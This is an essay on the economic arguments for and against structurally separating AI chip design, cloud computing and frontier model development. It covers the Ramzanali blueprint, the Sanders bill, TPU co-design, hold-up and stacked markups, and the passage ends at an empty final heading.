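# Economic arguments against separating AI chips, cloud computing and frontier models

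## What would be separated from what

Structural separation is a rule that forbids common ownership of specified lines of business. Congress has applied it to railroads and banks, and since 2023 scholars, campaign groups and a few legislators have proposed it for artificial intelligence, where some companies own the chips, the data centres and the models. Opponents object largely on economic grounds. They argue that chips and models work better when one firm designs both, that large integrated firms produce at lower cost, that only a rich parent company can pay for training the most advanced models, that separate firms would each add a markup, and that a breakup would slow innovation. The strength of each argument depends on which businesses would be separated, and the proposals differ on this.

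### The layers and their owners

The industry calls the layers of AI supply the AI stack, and each layer depends on the one beneath it. Specialised chips are at the bottom. The next layer is cloud computing, in which the owners of data centres rent out computing over the internet. Developers use those data centres to train and run the third layer, models such as GPT or Claude. Applications such as ChatGPT are at the top. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025), a legislative blueprint from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, divides the stack this way, and *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) uses much the same four layers.

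The table below shows what six companies held by mid-2026. It combines a survey by the technology news site TechTalks, *How the AI arms race moved from smart models to full-stack infrastructure*, with Ramzanali's inventory from September 2025.

| Company | Chips | Cloud and data centres | Models | Applications | Buys or rents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google (Alphabet) | Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) | Google Cloud | Gemini; stake in Anthropic | Search, Workspace, Gemini app | Some capacity from CoreWeave, a specialist AI cloud |
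| Amazon | Trainium, Inferentia | Amazon Web Services (AWS) | Nova Act; stake in Anthropic | Alexa | Some chips from outside suppliers |
| Microsoft | Maia | Azure | Phi, MAI; stake in OpenAI | Copilot, Microsoft 365 | OpenAI's models; capacity from CoreWeave |
| Nvidia | The dominant AI chips | A cloud service; stakes in CoreWeave and Nebius | Nemotron | | Chip manufacture from TSMC |
| OpenAI | Jalapeño, with Broadcom, planned for the end of 2026 | Share in the Stargate data-centre venture | GPT | ChatGPT | Nvidia chips; cloud capacity |
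| Anthropic | Uses Amazon's | Building data centres with FluidStack | Claude | Claude app | Cloud capacity from Amazon and SpaceX |

Ramzanali counts Amazon, Microsoft and Google as integrated across every layer, while TechTalks counts only Google. They differ more over how good each company's products are than over what it owns. Microsoft's own MAI models are not among the most capable in existence, and Amazon's strongest claim to the model layer is its investment in Anthropic. Only Google wholly owns a leading contender at each of the four layers, so a rule separating any layer from the others would hurt Google most.

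Investments further complicate any separation. According to Ramzanali's 2025 figures, Microsoft had invested nearly $14 billion in OpenAI, Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic, and Alphabet held about 14% of Anthropic. A rule that covered only outright ownership would not apply to any of these investments.

TechTalks concludes that no firm can survive on a single layer. I would be a mistake to read that as evidence of efficiency.

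OpenAI turned to its own chip to avoid Nvidia's prices. That is a good reason to integrate when a supplier has market power, but it does not show that integrated production costs less. Anthropic competes in frontier models but rents much of its computing capacity. It pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month to use the Colossus supercomputer. SpaceX also competes with Anthropic, since it owns the Grok models and in June 2026 bought the maker of the coding tool Cursor for $60 billion.

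### The case for separation

That overlap is the core of the case for separation. A company that rents computing to model developers and also builds models competes with its own customers. It can charge them more, serve them last when chips run short, or study how they use the service and copy what sells. Khan (2019), in *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce*, made this argument about online platforms, citing examples such as Spotify's complaint that Apple had kept its app out of the App Store while promoting Apple Music. Narechania and Sitaraman apply the argument to AI. They would treat cloud computing like electricity, as a commodity open to every user, and they expect cloud firms barred from the layers above to put more effort into the cloud itself. They also prefer separation to a rule against discrimination because it is easier to enforce. A regulator can easily check whether a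 firm owns a forbidden business, but has to monitor the firm's conduct to prove that it gave a rival worse service. Khan's evidence comes from app stores, search and online retail, so applying the argument to rented computing is an inference, which the American and British competition authorities' inquiries help to test.

Khan distinguishes functional separation, in which one owner keeps both businesses but runs them through independent affiliates, from full separation, which requires different owners and managers. Khan doubts that anything less than full separation would work, because regulators would have to police the flow of information between affiliates. Most current AI proposals call for full separation.

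### Three proposals

Ramzanali would separate infrastructure as a service (rented processing, storage and networking) and platform as a service (rented tools for running one's own programs) from AI models, AI applications and software as a service (finished programs such as web-based email). A company could sell products from only one of these two groups. The blueprint's sample bill would take effect twelve months after enactment and would also forbid the separated firms to share directors or staff. A companion section regulates conduct, including a ban on volume discounts.

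The sample bill has no size threshold, on the reasoning that small businesses play no meaningful part in the cloud market and that new entrants should meet the same standards. Nvidia would therefore have to choose between its cloud service and its Nemotron models, and SpaceX between renting out Colossus and owning Grok. The bill defines control as at least 25% of a company's stock, profits or board appointments, but it also prohibits any "beneficial interest", which it defines as access to competitively sensitive information or the ability to affect strategic decisions. Alphabet's 14% stake in Anthropic is below the 25% threshold but might still count as a beneficial interest.

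Computing that a firm runs only for itself is exempt. Ramzanali gives Meta's data centres as an example and accepts that this leaves some vertical integration (ownership by one firm of successive layers of supply) in place. Nothing in the separation section forbids a model developer from designing chips and using them in its own data centres, provided it does not rent out the capacity. Google could apparently comply by selling its cloud business while keeping Gemini, its TPUs and enough data centres to run them.

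In another respect, the sample bill goes further than the blueprint's summary of it. It bars a cloud provider from any line of business that "utilizes" an AI model, except for models that serve only the provider's own operations, and it counts a cloud firm's parent as a cloud provider too. Amazon's online store uses AI, so on a literal reading AWS would have to separate from Amazon entirely. Ramzanali envisions a standalone AWS and argues that shareholders might gain, since some customers hesitate to buy computing from a competitor and investors often value conglomerates at less than the sum of their parts. But the three companies have been free to spin off their cloud businesses for years and have not done so. Either their managers value size for its own sake, or they see benefits from integration that the outside estimates leave out.

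The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, offers several possible forms of separation rather than a draft law like Ramzanali's. Its *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* lists keeping cloud companies out of the market for foundation models (the large general-purpose models on which others build), making the big technology firms divest their cloud businesses, keeping model companies out of other AI markets, and preventing chip designers from investing in AI developers. It sets no thresholds, deadlines or exemptions. The item on chip designers concerns investment, so its wording would cover a stake in an outside laboratory but not obviously a model that Nvidia or Google builds in-house.

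Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) would require separation for a different reason. The bill would tax large AI companies by taking half of their equity into a public fund, and *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that it requires separation so that the tax falls only on AI businesses. After 90 days, Section 4 would bar each company from conducting or financing any business other than AI, and from sharing officers or directors or entering joint ventures with non-AI companies. It would also bar any entity engaged in another business from holding a stake in the company. This would end Amazon's stake in Anthropic and Microsoft's in OpenAI, and read strictly it could exclude many ordinary investors as well.

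By contrast, the bill would not separate AI activities from one another. It defines an AI business to include data centres, the semiconductors and other equipment in them, models trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, and advanced robotics, and it applies to companies with more than $200 million in yearly receipts from these activities. Google's TPUs, AI data centres and Gemini could stay together if they were separated from Search and YouTube. Ordinary cloud services are harder to classify. A data centre counts if its owner uses it to develop or run AI models at scale, or if it draws more than 20 megawatts and has the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware. An older AWS site that hosts websites might meet neither condition, in which case the bill would split AWS itself.

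Sanders introduced the bill in the U.S. Senate as S. 4825 on 18 June 2026. BillTrack50 (2026), a legislative tracking service, lists one sponsor and no action since the bill was referred to the Finance Committee that day. Roll Call judged the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress, and it will lapse in January 2027 if the present Congress does not pass it.

### Three splits and a test

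The proposals contain three distinct cuts:

- The chip–model split: a firm that designs AI chips may not own a frontier model developer. AI Now's item on chip designers comes closest to it. Neither Ramzanali's sample bill nor the Sanders bill contains it.
- The cloud–model split: a firm that sells cloud computing may not own AI models or applications. This is Ramzanali's main line and one of AI Now's options. Narechania and Sitaraman favour it too, and would let chips and cloud stay under one owner if regulators found that useful.
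- The AI–parent split: AI businesses may not share an owner with other businesses such as search, advertising or retail. This is the Sanders bill's cut, and Ramzanali's wording comes near it for any parent that owns a cloud.

An argument against one of these splits may not apply to another. If designing chips and models together saves a lot of money, that is a serious objection to the chip–model split, but it doesn't count against the Sanders bill, which leaves the two together. So an efficiency counts against a split only if the split destroys it and contracts between the separate firms cannot restore it.

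Very large data centres have low unit costs. If Amazon had to give up AWS, the buildings would pass to new owners intact and their running costs need not change, so this saving fails the first condition. The second condition calls for more judgement. Nvidia designs its chips and TSMC manufactures them, which shows that separate firms can coordinate very demanding technical work by contract. But once a developer has written its software around one supplier's chip, the supplier can press for better terms, a problem economists call hold-up. Both firms may also be reluctant to share plans for products still years away. Where a contract recovers most of a saving, only the remainder counts against the split.

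An efficiency that meets both conditions is a valid argument against separation, though not necessarily a decisive one. Khan concedes that separation can raise prices by bringing back double markups and can reduce a platform's incentive to invest. Khan would weigh those losses against the innovation expected from outside firms that no longer fear exclusion or copying.

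## Designing chips, data centres and models together

Co-design means designing a chip and the models that run on it together, so that each suits the other. It is the efficiency cited by opponents of separation that is most directly connected to common ownership, because chip and model engineers have to share plans years before a product exists. Google has designed its own AI chips for about a decade, and most of the published evidence comes from its engineers.

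### From forecast to finished model

*Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports that designing, manufacturing and deploying an AI chip takes two to three years. Models change much faster, so chip design has to begin with a forecast. Model designers estimate which operations future models will perform most often, how precisely the chip must store each number, how much data has to sit close to the processor, and how much traffic will pass between chips. Chip designers then build fixed hardware around these estimates.

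The eighth TPU generation, which Google announced in April 2026, shows how such forecasts shape chip design. It consists of two chips, the TPU 8t for training models and the TPU 8i for running them (inference). While a model writes a long answer, it keeps intermediate results for all the text so far in a store called the KV cache, and fetching them from memory outside the processor is slow. Vahdat writes in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that Google sized the 8i's on-chip memory for the KV caches of reasoning models in everyday use. The chip has 384 megabytes of this memory, three times as much as Ironwood, the previous TPU.

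Traffic between chips also mattered. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which send each piece of text to a few of many specialised sub-networks, and these may be on any chip in the system. Earlier large TPU systems linked each chip only to its neighbours in a three-dimensional grid whose rows wrap around into rings. In *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*, Gupta and Mugazambi (2026) calculate the longest trip across 1,024 chips in an 8 by 8 by 16 grid. A message never has to go more than halfway round any ring, so the longest trip takes 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops. The 8i has more direct long-distance links, and its longest trip takes seven hops. Google says this cuts delay by up to 50% for work that involves heavy communication between chips.

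A compiler called XLA translates a model's mathematics into instructions for the particular chip and its network, so developers do not have to rewrite their code for each chip generation. Model designers also shape the next model to fit the chip. For example, Ironwood's matrix units multiply blocks of 256 by 256 numbers, so a layer whose width is a multiple of 256 leaves less of their capacity unused. Google's own staff can start this work before the chip is public. Jouppi and colleagues do not say how many months this saves, but they argue that co-design "inside a single organization" makes tuned models available as soon as a new TPU appears, whereas outsiders can start only after its release.

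### How much of the gain comes from joint design

Google reports large gains, but its engineers do not say how much came from joint design and how much from newer manufacturing. Readers can work out part of the split from the engineers' figures.

| Comparison | Gain | What can be separated out |
|---|---|---|
| TPU v2 (2017) to Ironwood (2025), peak speed of a full system | About 3,600 times | 36 times as many chips; a factor of 2 from 8-bit numbers; about 50 from everything else, including manufacturing |
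| TPU v5p (2023) to Ironwood, peak speed per watt | About 5.6 times | A factor of 2 from 8-bit numbers; about 2.8 from everything else |
| Ironwood to TPU 8t, training per dollar | Up to 2.7 times | No breakdown |
| Ironwood to TPU 8i, inference per dollar | Up to 1.8 times | No breakdown |
| Ironwood to either new chip, performance per watt | Up to 2 times | No breakdown |

Peak figures describe what a chip could do if it never waited for data. Jouppi and colleagues also report the carbon emissions from electricity for each operation the chips actually carried out, which fell by a factor of about 3.7 between the v5p and Ironwood. If the electricity supply was the same, energy efficiency in real use rose by about 3.7 times, well short of the 5.6 times implied by the peak figures.

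Ironwood's peak speed is 4.6 petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion operations per second) with 8-bit numbers, and the 8t's is 12.6 with 4-bit numbers. Halving the bits doubles the speed of the matrix units, so at equal precision the 8t would be only about 1.4 times as fast as Ironwood. Some of the credit for the doubling belongs to joint design, since somebody has to build models that stay accurate with such coarse numbers. But Nvidia and AMD also sell chips with 4-bit arithmetic, and Tom's Hardware puts their newest ones at roughly three times the TPU's raw speed per processor. A slower chip can still be the cheaper way to run Gemini, but these rival chips suggest that lower precision, the largest gain that anyone can isolate, doesn't depend on owning a model developer.

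Manufacturing accounts for an unknown part of the rest, and sources disagree even on which process is used. Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC makes the eighth generation on its 3-nanometre family of processes, while NAND Research gives 2 nanometres. The shorter network path is easier to credit to design, because it comes from how the links are arranged.

A more basic problem with all of these comparisons is that Google co-designed the older TPUs too, so a new TPU's lead over an old one measures progress over time and is little evidence about the effect of common ownership. A proper test would compare the cost of running the same model on a TPU and on an independent firm's chip of the same date and manufacturing process. When Google announced the first TPU in 2016, it offered 30 times the performance per watt of contemporary graphics chips. But those were general graphics processors, so the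 figure mostly reflects the benefit of specialising in AI, which independent chip firms have since done too.

Jouppi and colleagues also provide some evidence that chip designers don't need to forecast models closely. Every training TPU through Ironwood has kept the basic layout of TPU v2, which Google was already developing in 2016. Google chose that layout before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was published, yet transformers now make up 74% of the workload on its training TPUs. A few sound, general design choices let the chip handle a change that nobody had forecast. The 8i differs more from the earlier chips, with a new network and new circuits for combining results across processors, so a close fit between chip and model may be worth more for inference than it was for training.

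### Why one owner might do it better

Separate companies could carry out every step above. Stratechery's 2024 essay *AI Integration and Modularization* starts from the economist Ronald Coase's explanation of why they might not, which is that a firm takes over an activity when organising it internally costs less than buying it in the market. Oliver Williamson later argued that buying becomes expensive when one side must make investments that are worth little outside the relationship, and a chip for a single developer is such an investment.

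In 1978, Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian showed how to measure the danger. Suppose a designer spends $1 billion developing a chip for one AI developer and expects to earn $1.5 billion from it after manufacturing costs, while the next-best customer would pay only $600 million. Once the designer has spent the money, the developer can demand a lower price, and the designer is better off accepting anything above $600 million than walking away. Up to $900 million is therefore open to renegotiation. This problem is called hold-up, and the developer faces it too once its software depends on the chip. A designer who expects hold-up will make a more general chip that other customers could use but that suits the developer less well.

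A long-term contract can settle the price in advance, but it cannot anticipate every event, such as a new kind of model appearing halfway through the chip's development. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in 1986 that ownership matters because the owner of an asset decides whatever the contract leaves open. In their theory, a model developer that buys the chip designer no longer has to fear that the designer will demand better terms, but the chip engineers lose bargaining power and with it some of the reward for a better design.

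Integration has other drawbacks. The model team may have to use the in-house chip when a rival's is better, and the chip team has to satisfy cloud customers whose needs differ from the model team's. Microsoft had its own inference chip by 2024, but Stratechery noted that the vast majority of Microsoft's workloads still ran on Nvidia's chips. The same essay set out Clayton Christensen's argument for integration, which is that standard interfaces between components restrict design freedom when a product does not yet meet customers' needs. Stratechery still expected the larger gains in AI to go to firms that supply one layer to everybody.

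The market for TPUs has since moved that way. According to *AI: Google's TPU Moment* (Parekh, 2026), Oracle will rent out TPUs from 2027, and OpenAI reportedly plans to buy them. In the example above, each additional buyer raises the $600 million and shrinks the sum at risk, so the hold-up argument for owning a chip's designer weakens as the chip gains customers.

### Co-design by contract

Google itself relies on contracts for part of the work. Broadcom was its exclusive outside partner in TPU development from 2015 until MediaTek joined for the eighth generation, according to Tom's Hardware, and TSMC manufactures the chips. Google and its suppliers have thus shared confidential plans for a decade. A supplier in this position still depends on its customer's orders. *Google soll 2027 ein Fünftel weniger Broadcom-Chips bestellen* (Seyfferth, 2026) describes a report that Google would order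 about a million fewer TPUs from Broadcom for 2027, and Broadcom's shares fell 11%.

Anthropic and Amazon come closer to the case that matters, in which the model developer and the chip designer are under different control. Amazon says that Anthropic works with Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip-design unit, on future Trainium chips, and that feedback from training Claude shapes them. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, found that the first software settings for Trainium3 suited expert programmers at Amazon and Anthropic rather than the wider research community. Hold-up should discourage this kind of specialisation, which is backed by a very large spending commitment. Futurum Group's *Is Anthropic's $100 Billion Pact for AWS Silicon a Bargain* reports that Anthropic agreed in April 2026 to spend more than $100 billion with AWS over ten years, covering current and future generations of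 Trainium.

Google's TPUs provide a different test, because Google designed them around Gemini and Anthropic adapts its models to them. Parekh links about $400 billion of Anthropic's computing commitments to TPUs. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first in November 2026, ahead of Google's own models, so a developer can reach the frontier on rented machines despite this handicap. The ranking does not show whether Anthropic pays more than Google for the same result, and co-design should help most with cost.

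OpenAI's chip with Broadcom has yet to produce comparable evidence. Hsiao (2026), in *Broadcom advances OpenAI custom chip program, expands Anthropic AI compute initiative*, reported progress in June, and deployment was due by the end of 2026. The project is also an awkward example of separation because OpenAI is commissioning the chip for its own models. A strict chip–model split might treat OpenAI as a chip designer and forbid the project.

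The contracts contain elaborate protection against hold-up. Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, even if it leaves the capacity idle, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. It can end the agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches them and fails to fix the breach (Zinner, 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*). By contrast, either side can cancel Anthropic's deals with SpaceX on 90 days' notice after the first few months of 2027. The theory predicts looser terms for these deals because SpaceX supplies Nvidia chips, which many other customers could use. Microsoft's binding minimum fits the theory less well, since its cloud has also relied mainly on Nvidia chips.

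Anthropic protects itself by spreading its work across suppliers. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, describes software that moves jobs among Trainium, TPU, Nvidia and AMD chips. Anthropic says this software took years of significant investment. A developer with a dependable in-house chip could avoid much of that expense. Anthropic also warns in its prospectus that its suppliers, who compete with it, may put their own computing needs first and learn about its business. Integration creates part of that danger. If Google's chip business were a separate company, Anthropic and OpenAI would have less reason to hide their plans from it, and co-design by contract would become easier.

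### Do the contracts need shares?

Amazon, Google and Microsoft also own shares in Anthropic, and the Sanders bill would force them to sell. Ramzanali's might too. If co-design by contract works only between a company and its shareholders, these bills would prevent it as well as co-design within a single company.

Some of Anthropic's financing is tied to computing. Zinner reports that Amazon will provide up to $15 billion more in steps of $5 billion, each available when Anthropic reaches a computing capacity milestone. Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42 billion at 9% interest. Rijo (2026) found in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Anthropic can use the loan only to pay its chip rent.

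The design work seems to depend less on shareholdings. An Annapurna director told Semafor that its collaboration with Anthropic began before Amazon invested. The stakes are also too small to do much to prevent hold-up. Anthropic's agreements cap Amazon at 12% and Google at 14.99%, though each investor can waive its own cap. If Amazon used its position to extract an extra dollar from Anthropic, it would lose at most 12 cents as a shareholder. Owning shares in a company also doesn't guarantee that it will keep using the investor's chips. Nvidia has invested tens of billions of dollars in OpenAI, which is now reportedly turning to TPUs. Banning the stakes would hurt Anthropic mainly by closing off a source of capital.

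In Ramzanali's sample bill, the ban on a "beneficial interest" could do more damage to co-design because it extends to sensitive information. Annapurna learns how Anthropic trains Claude, and on a literal reading that exchange could be unlawful even if Amazon owned no shares in Anthropic. The drafters would need to add an exception for technical cooperation.

### Sharing one fleet

Common ownership may also save money by letting different services share machines. Google Cloud runs Gemini, Google's consumer AI services and its business customers' AI on the same infrastructure. This is an economy of scope, meaning that one firm can make several products for less than it would cost to make them separately. The saving arises because different users' demand does not all peak at once.

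Suppose three groups of users each need 100 units of computing on average, with a standard deviation of 30, and each fleet of chips keeps two standard deviations in reserve. Three separate fleets need 160 units each, or 480 in total. If the three demands vary independently, the standard deviation of their sum is 30 × √3, or about 52, so a single shared fleet needs about 404 units, which is 16% less. If all three rise and fall together, the saving disappears. Google's hardware makes this kind of sharing easier because its optical switches let a job run on blocks of 64 chips anywhere in a system.

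The saving from pooling demand requires a single operator, but that operator need not own the models. An independent cloud company could pool demand from Gemini, Claude and thousands of smaller customers, though its contracts might work less smoothly than Google's internal scheduling. Google can lend Gemini's idle chips to a cloud customer for a night, whereas Anthropic has to pay its contracted minimum even when it has no use for the machines, unless it negotiates a right to resell the capacity. In a shortage, Google's flexibility creates the conflict of interest that critics complain about, because Google decides whether its own models or its customers have to wait for chips.

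### Which split would break co-design

Only the chip–model split would forbid co-design under one owner. It would force Google to give up either its TPU business or Gemini. Google could still co-design by contract, but it would lose its head start on each new chip and spend more on guarding secrets and writing long agreements. Nobody has published an estimate of this loss, but Anthropic's work with Amazon suggests that it is much smaller than the gains Google advertises for each new TPU.

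The cloud–model split would do less harm, because the blueprint's exemption for in-house computing would let Google keep TPUs and Gemini together. Google could probably still sell the chips to Oracle or to a newly independent Google Cloud, but it could no longer share a fleet with cloud customers. Amazon's Trainium would presumably stay with AWS, whose most important chip-design partner is already a separate company.

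The Sanders bill's separation of AI businesses from their parent companies would leave the co-design of chips, data centres and models intact, but Google Search and YouTube would have to buy their AI computing from the separated AI company or build their own.

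## Fixed costs, stacked markups and the funding of frontier training

A separate AI company would charge Google Search a margin on computing that Search now gets roughly at cost. Opponents of separation expect a similar markup at every new boundary between firms, and they expect a separated AI company to pay more for capital. Both arguments start from the industry's high fixed costs, which stay the same however much a firm sells.

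### What training and data centres cost

The most expensive training runs now cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4 did in 2023. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* takes these estimates from a database kept by Epoch AI, a research group. The estimates cover only energy and the wear on hardware during the run. An older study by Epoch AI also included staff, who accounted for 29–49% of development costs, compared with 47–67% for hardware and 2–6% for energy. It projected that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

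Developers spend much more on the experiments before a final training run than on the run itself. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs accounted for roughly $0.5 billion of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024. Developers also pay for the computing needed to serve users. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data centre needs $38 billion up front.

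The large technology companies Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX plan up to $828 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Amazon's share is $220 billion. That is about $600 million a day, which would pay for a frontier training run. The totals include some spending unrelated to AI, such as on Amazon's warehouses and SpaceX's rockets. Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier.

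Costs like these produce economies of scale, where the cost per unit falls as output of one product grows. If a training run costs $500 million, each subscriber has to pay $50 towards it when the model has 10 million subscribers, but only $5 when it has 100 million. This helps explain why so few firms train frontier models. It is a weak argument for owning several layers, because a developer spreads the cost of a run by selling more of the same model, as Anthropic does through rival clouds.

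Data centres have economies of scale too. Ramzanali accepts this and adds that the parent companies act as anchor tenants, large and reliable customers that helped their clouds grow. A standalone AWS might lose some of Amazon's business, but Amazon would still need computing and could buy it from AWS under contract.

### How markups stack

An AI developer that charged only its marginal cost (the cost of supplying one more unit) would cover its electricity but not the cost of training its models. Every layer with large fixed costs therefore has to charge more than marginal cost, even if it makes no unusual profit. The firm that buys from that layer treats the full price as its own marginal cost and adds its own margin. Economists call this problem double marginalization, and Joseph Spengler analysed it in 1950.

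Suppose that demand for an AI service is P = 100 − Q, where P is the price and Q the number of units sold, and that the only cost of supplying the service is 20 per unit for computing. A monopolist that pays w per unit for computing earns a profit of (100 − Q − w)Q, which is largest when Q = (100 − w)/2. An integrated firm pays 20, so it sells 40 units at a price of 60.

If a separate monopolist sells the computing at a price of w per unit, the model developer will buy (100 − w)/2 units. The computing firm then earns (w − 20)(100 − w)/2, which is highest when w is 60. At that price, the developer buys 20 units and charges 80 for each. With separate monopolists for chips, cloud and models, the chip maker charges 60 per unit, the cloud provider 80 and the model developer 90, and each additional monopolist halves sales.

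| Arrangement | Final price | Units sold | Sellers' combined profit | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One integrated monopolist | 60 | 40 | 1,600 | 800 |
| Separate computing and model monopolists | 80 | 20 | 1,200 | 200 |
| Separate chip, cloud and model monopolists | 90 | 10 | 700 | 50 |
| Break-even computing firm with a fixed cost of 700, and a model monopolist | 73 | 27 | 733 | 366 |

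Buyers' surplus is the difference between what buyers were willing to pay and what they do pay. Buyers and sellers both lose when the markups stack, which is unusual for a price increase.

The last row is closer to real cloud computing. The computing firm has a fixed cost of 700, and competition holds its profit to zero. It breaks even at a price of about 45.9, and the developer's markup raises the final price to about 73. An integrated monopolist with the same fixed cost would still charge 60, because a fixed cost doesn't change the most profitable price, and would earn a profit of 900. So part of the stacked-markup problem can remain even when competition eliminates the computing firm's profit.

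Nvidia, the obvious current example, reported a gross margin of 75% for the financial year that ended in January 2025 and has remained extremely profitable since. At that margin, a chip that costs $10,000 to make sells for $40,000. Part of the difference pays for research, so it is not all profit. But a cloud company has to recover the full $40,000 in rent, and a developer sets its own prices on top of the rent. Google avoids Nvidia's margin when it runs Gemini on TPUs, though it still pays Broadcom's.

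Nvidia's margin is less useful as an argument against new separation rules, because Nvidia already sells to independent clouds and developers and no proposed split would create that boundary. Its customers pay high prices because they have had few good substitutes. Sales of TPUs to outside companies should reduce the margin by giving those customers an alternative.

### Competition and contracts

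If many firms sold identical computing and had no fixed costs, the price of computing in the example would fall to 20, and a separate developer would charge 60, the same as the integrated monopolist. If developers also competed, the final price would fall below 60. Supporters of separation hope for this outcome, since they expect more developers to enter once no cloud company competes with them. The integrated monopolist's price is therefore a weak benchmark because, although it is lower than the price under stacked monopolies, competition at both levels would lower it further.

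The two firms can also solve the problem by contract. The computing firm charges 20 a unit plus a fixed fee. The developer then sets its price at 60 and earns 1,600 before paying the fee. Any fee between 700 and 1,600 covers the computing firm's fixed cost without causing the developer a loss. Together the firms earn more than they would with a price per unit alone, so both have a reason to sign.

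Anthropic's contracts partly work this way. Because Anthropic owes Google a fixed minimum, an extra hour of computing within that commitment adds nothing to its bill, so it has no reason to price Claude as if every hour cost the full rent. This reasoning applies when machines are idle. When they are all busy, serving one customer means turning another away, so an integrated owner would charge a high price too. Capacity seems tight, since Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its spending forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers were delivering capacity late.

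Fixed fees suit large developers better than small ones. A startup that may not survive the year can't credibly promise to pay 700 in advance, so it will keep paying per unit.

Ramzanali's sample bill would make these contracts harder to write. It forbids cloud providers to offer "committed spend or other volume discounts", and a fixed fee with a low unit price is a volume discount because the average price falls as a customer buys more. With a fee of 700 and a unit price of 20, ten units cost 90 each and forty units cost 37.50 each. The blueprint objects to such discounts because cloud companies negotiate them privately, which makes prices hard to compare and gives customers a reason not to leave. The complaint is fair, but the bill would separate cloud from models and also ban one of the contracts that soften the effect on prices. An exception for published tariffs open to every developer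 would address most of the complaint.

### When integration raises prices

Unlike an independent supplier, an integrated firm that charges rival developers more for computing will win some of their customers for its own model, which gives it an added motive to raise the price. In 1983, Steven Salop and David Scheffman called this strategy "raising rivals' costs".

Suppose the computing monopolist in the example buys a developer whose model earns 40 a unit, and keeps selling computing to an independent developer. Suppose also that a quarter of the customers the independent loses switch to the in-house model. Each unit of computing sold to the independent then costs the integrated firm 20 to provide, plus an expected 10 in lost profit on its own model. If nothing else changes, its best price for computing rises from 60 to 65, and the independent's final price rises from 80 to 82.50. At the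 extreme, the firm refuses to supply the rival at all. Refusal is one form of foreclosure, which means denying rivals an input or customers, or supplying them on worse terms.

Poor service has the same effect as a high price. Ramzanali cites a Federal Trade Commission finding that one large cloud company gave a startup lower priority for scarce chips in order to serve a major AI partner. Integration tends to make the in-house model cheaper and rival models more expensive, and theory alone doesn't determine which effect is larger.

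Two studies of other industries measured both. *The Welfare Effects of Vertical Integration in Multichannel Television Markets* (Gregory Crawford, Robin Lee, Michael Whinston and Ali Yurukoglu, 2018) examined American regional sports channels, some of which belonged to cable companies. It used data from 2000 to 2010 to estimate what households watched, how distributors set subscription prices, and how channels and distributors bargained over fees. It then simulated mergers and divestitures. On average, integration lowered cable prices by about 1%, led more distributors to carry the channel, and benefited consumers.

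Those gains came under federal rules that required many integrated channels to deal with competing distributors. A loophole exempted channels delivered by land rather than by satellite, and cable companies in Philadelphia and San Diego used it to keep their sports channels from satellite rivals. The study therefore supports integration with a duty to supply rivals more than it supports integration alone. The 1% is also a poor guide to the size of the effect in AI. Computing is among a model developer's largest costs, whereas one sports channel is a small part of the cost of a cable package, so both the savings and the harm to rivals could be greater in AI.

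*The Competitive Impact of Vertical Integration by Multiproduct Firms* (Luco and Marshall, 2020) compares price changes in areas with and without an integrated bottler after Coca-Cola and PepsiCo bought their largest American bottlers in 2010. In some areas, those bottlers also handled Dr Pepper brands. Prices fell by about 1% for Coca-Cola's and PepsiCo's own drinks where integration removed a markup, but rose by slightly more than 1% for Dr Pepper drinks from the same bottlers. The bottlers now earned more on each Coke or Pepsi, so they had less to lose if a higher price drove customers away from Dr Pepper.

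Cloud companies are in a similar position to those bottlers. Amazon's Bedrock service sells access to Amazon's own models alongside those of Anthropic and other developers. If integration raises what Amazon earns on its own models, it also gives Amazon a reason to charge more for the others, even if Amazon never refuses to offer them.

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a theoretical model of integration in AI, but one layer higher, between a developer that licenses a foundation model and a "deployer" that adapts it into an application. In the first period, only one developer is selling. In the second, a new developer offers a competing foundation model at a low fee. If the first developer and the deployer integrate, the licence fee disappears, so the deployer invests more in the application. However, the integrated firm is also committed to its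 own foundation model and can't switch to the newcomer's.

The outcome depends on how much the deployer learns from using one particular model. In the paper's main numerical example, if there is no learning, its formulas give an independent deployer's application a quality of 3.1 in the first period and 14.1 in the second, after the deployer switches to a new model that is cheaper to license and adapt. The integrated firm's application has a quality of 6.25 in both periods. Users are better off with integration only if experience cuts the cost of adapting the same model again by about half. Xu and colleagues also consider an integrated firm that may use the rival model for some of its work, which reduces any loss from integration. Their analysis assumes that the two developers' models are equally capable, which leaves out a common reason for switching.

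Ramzanali's bill would not affect this kind of integration, because it does not separate models from applications, but AI Now's option of keeping model companies out of other AI markets would restrict it.

### Parent companies against outside investors

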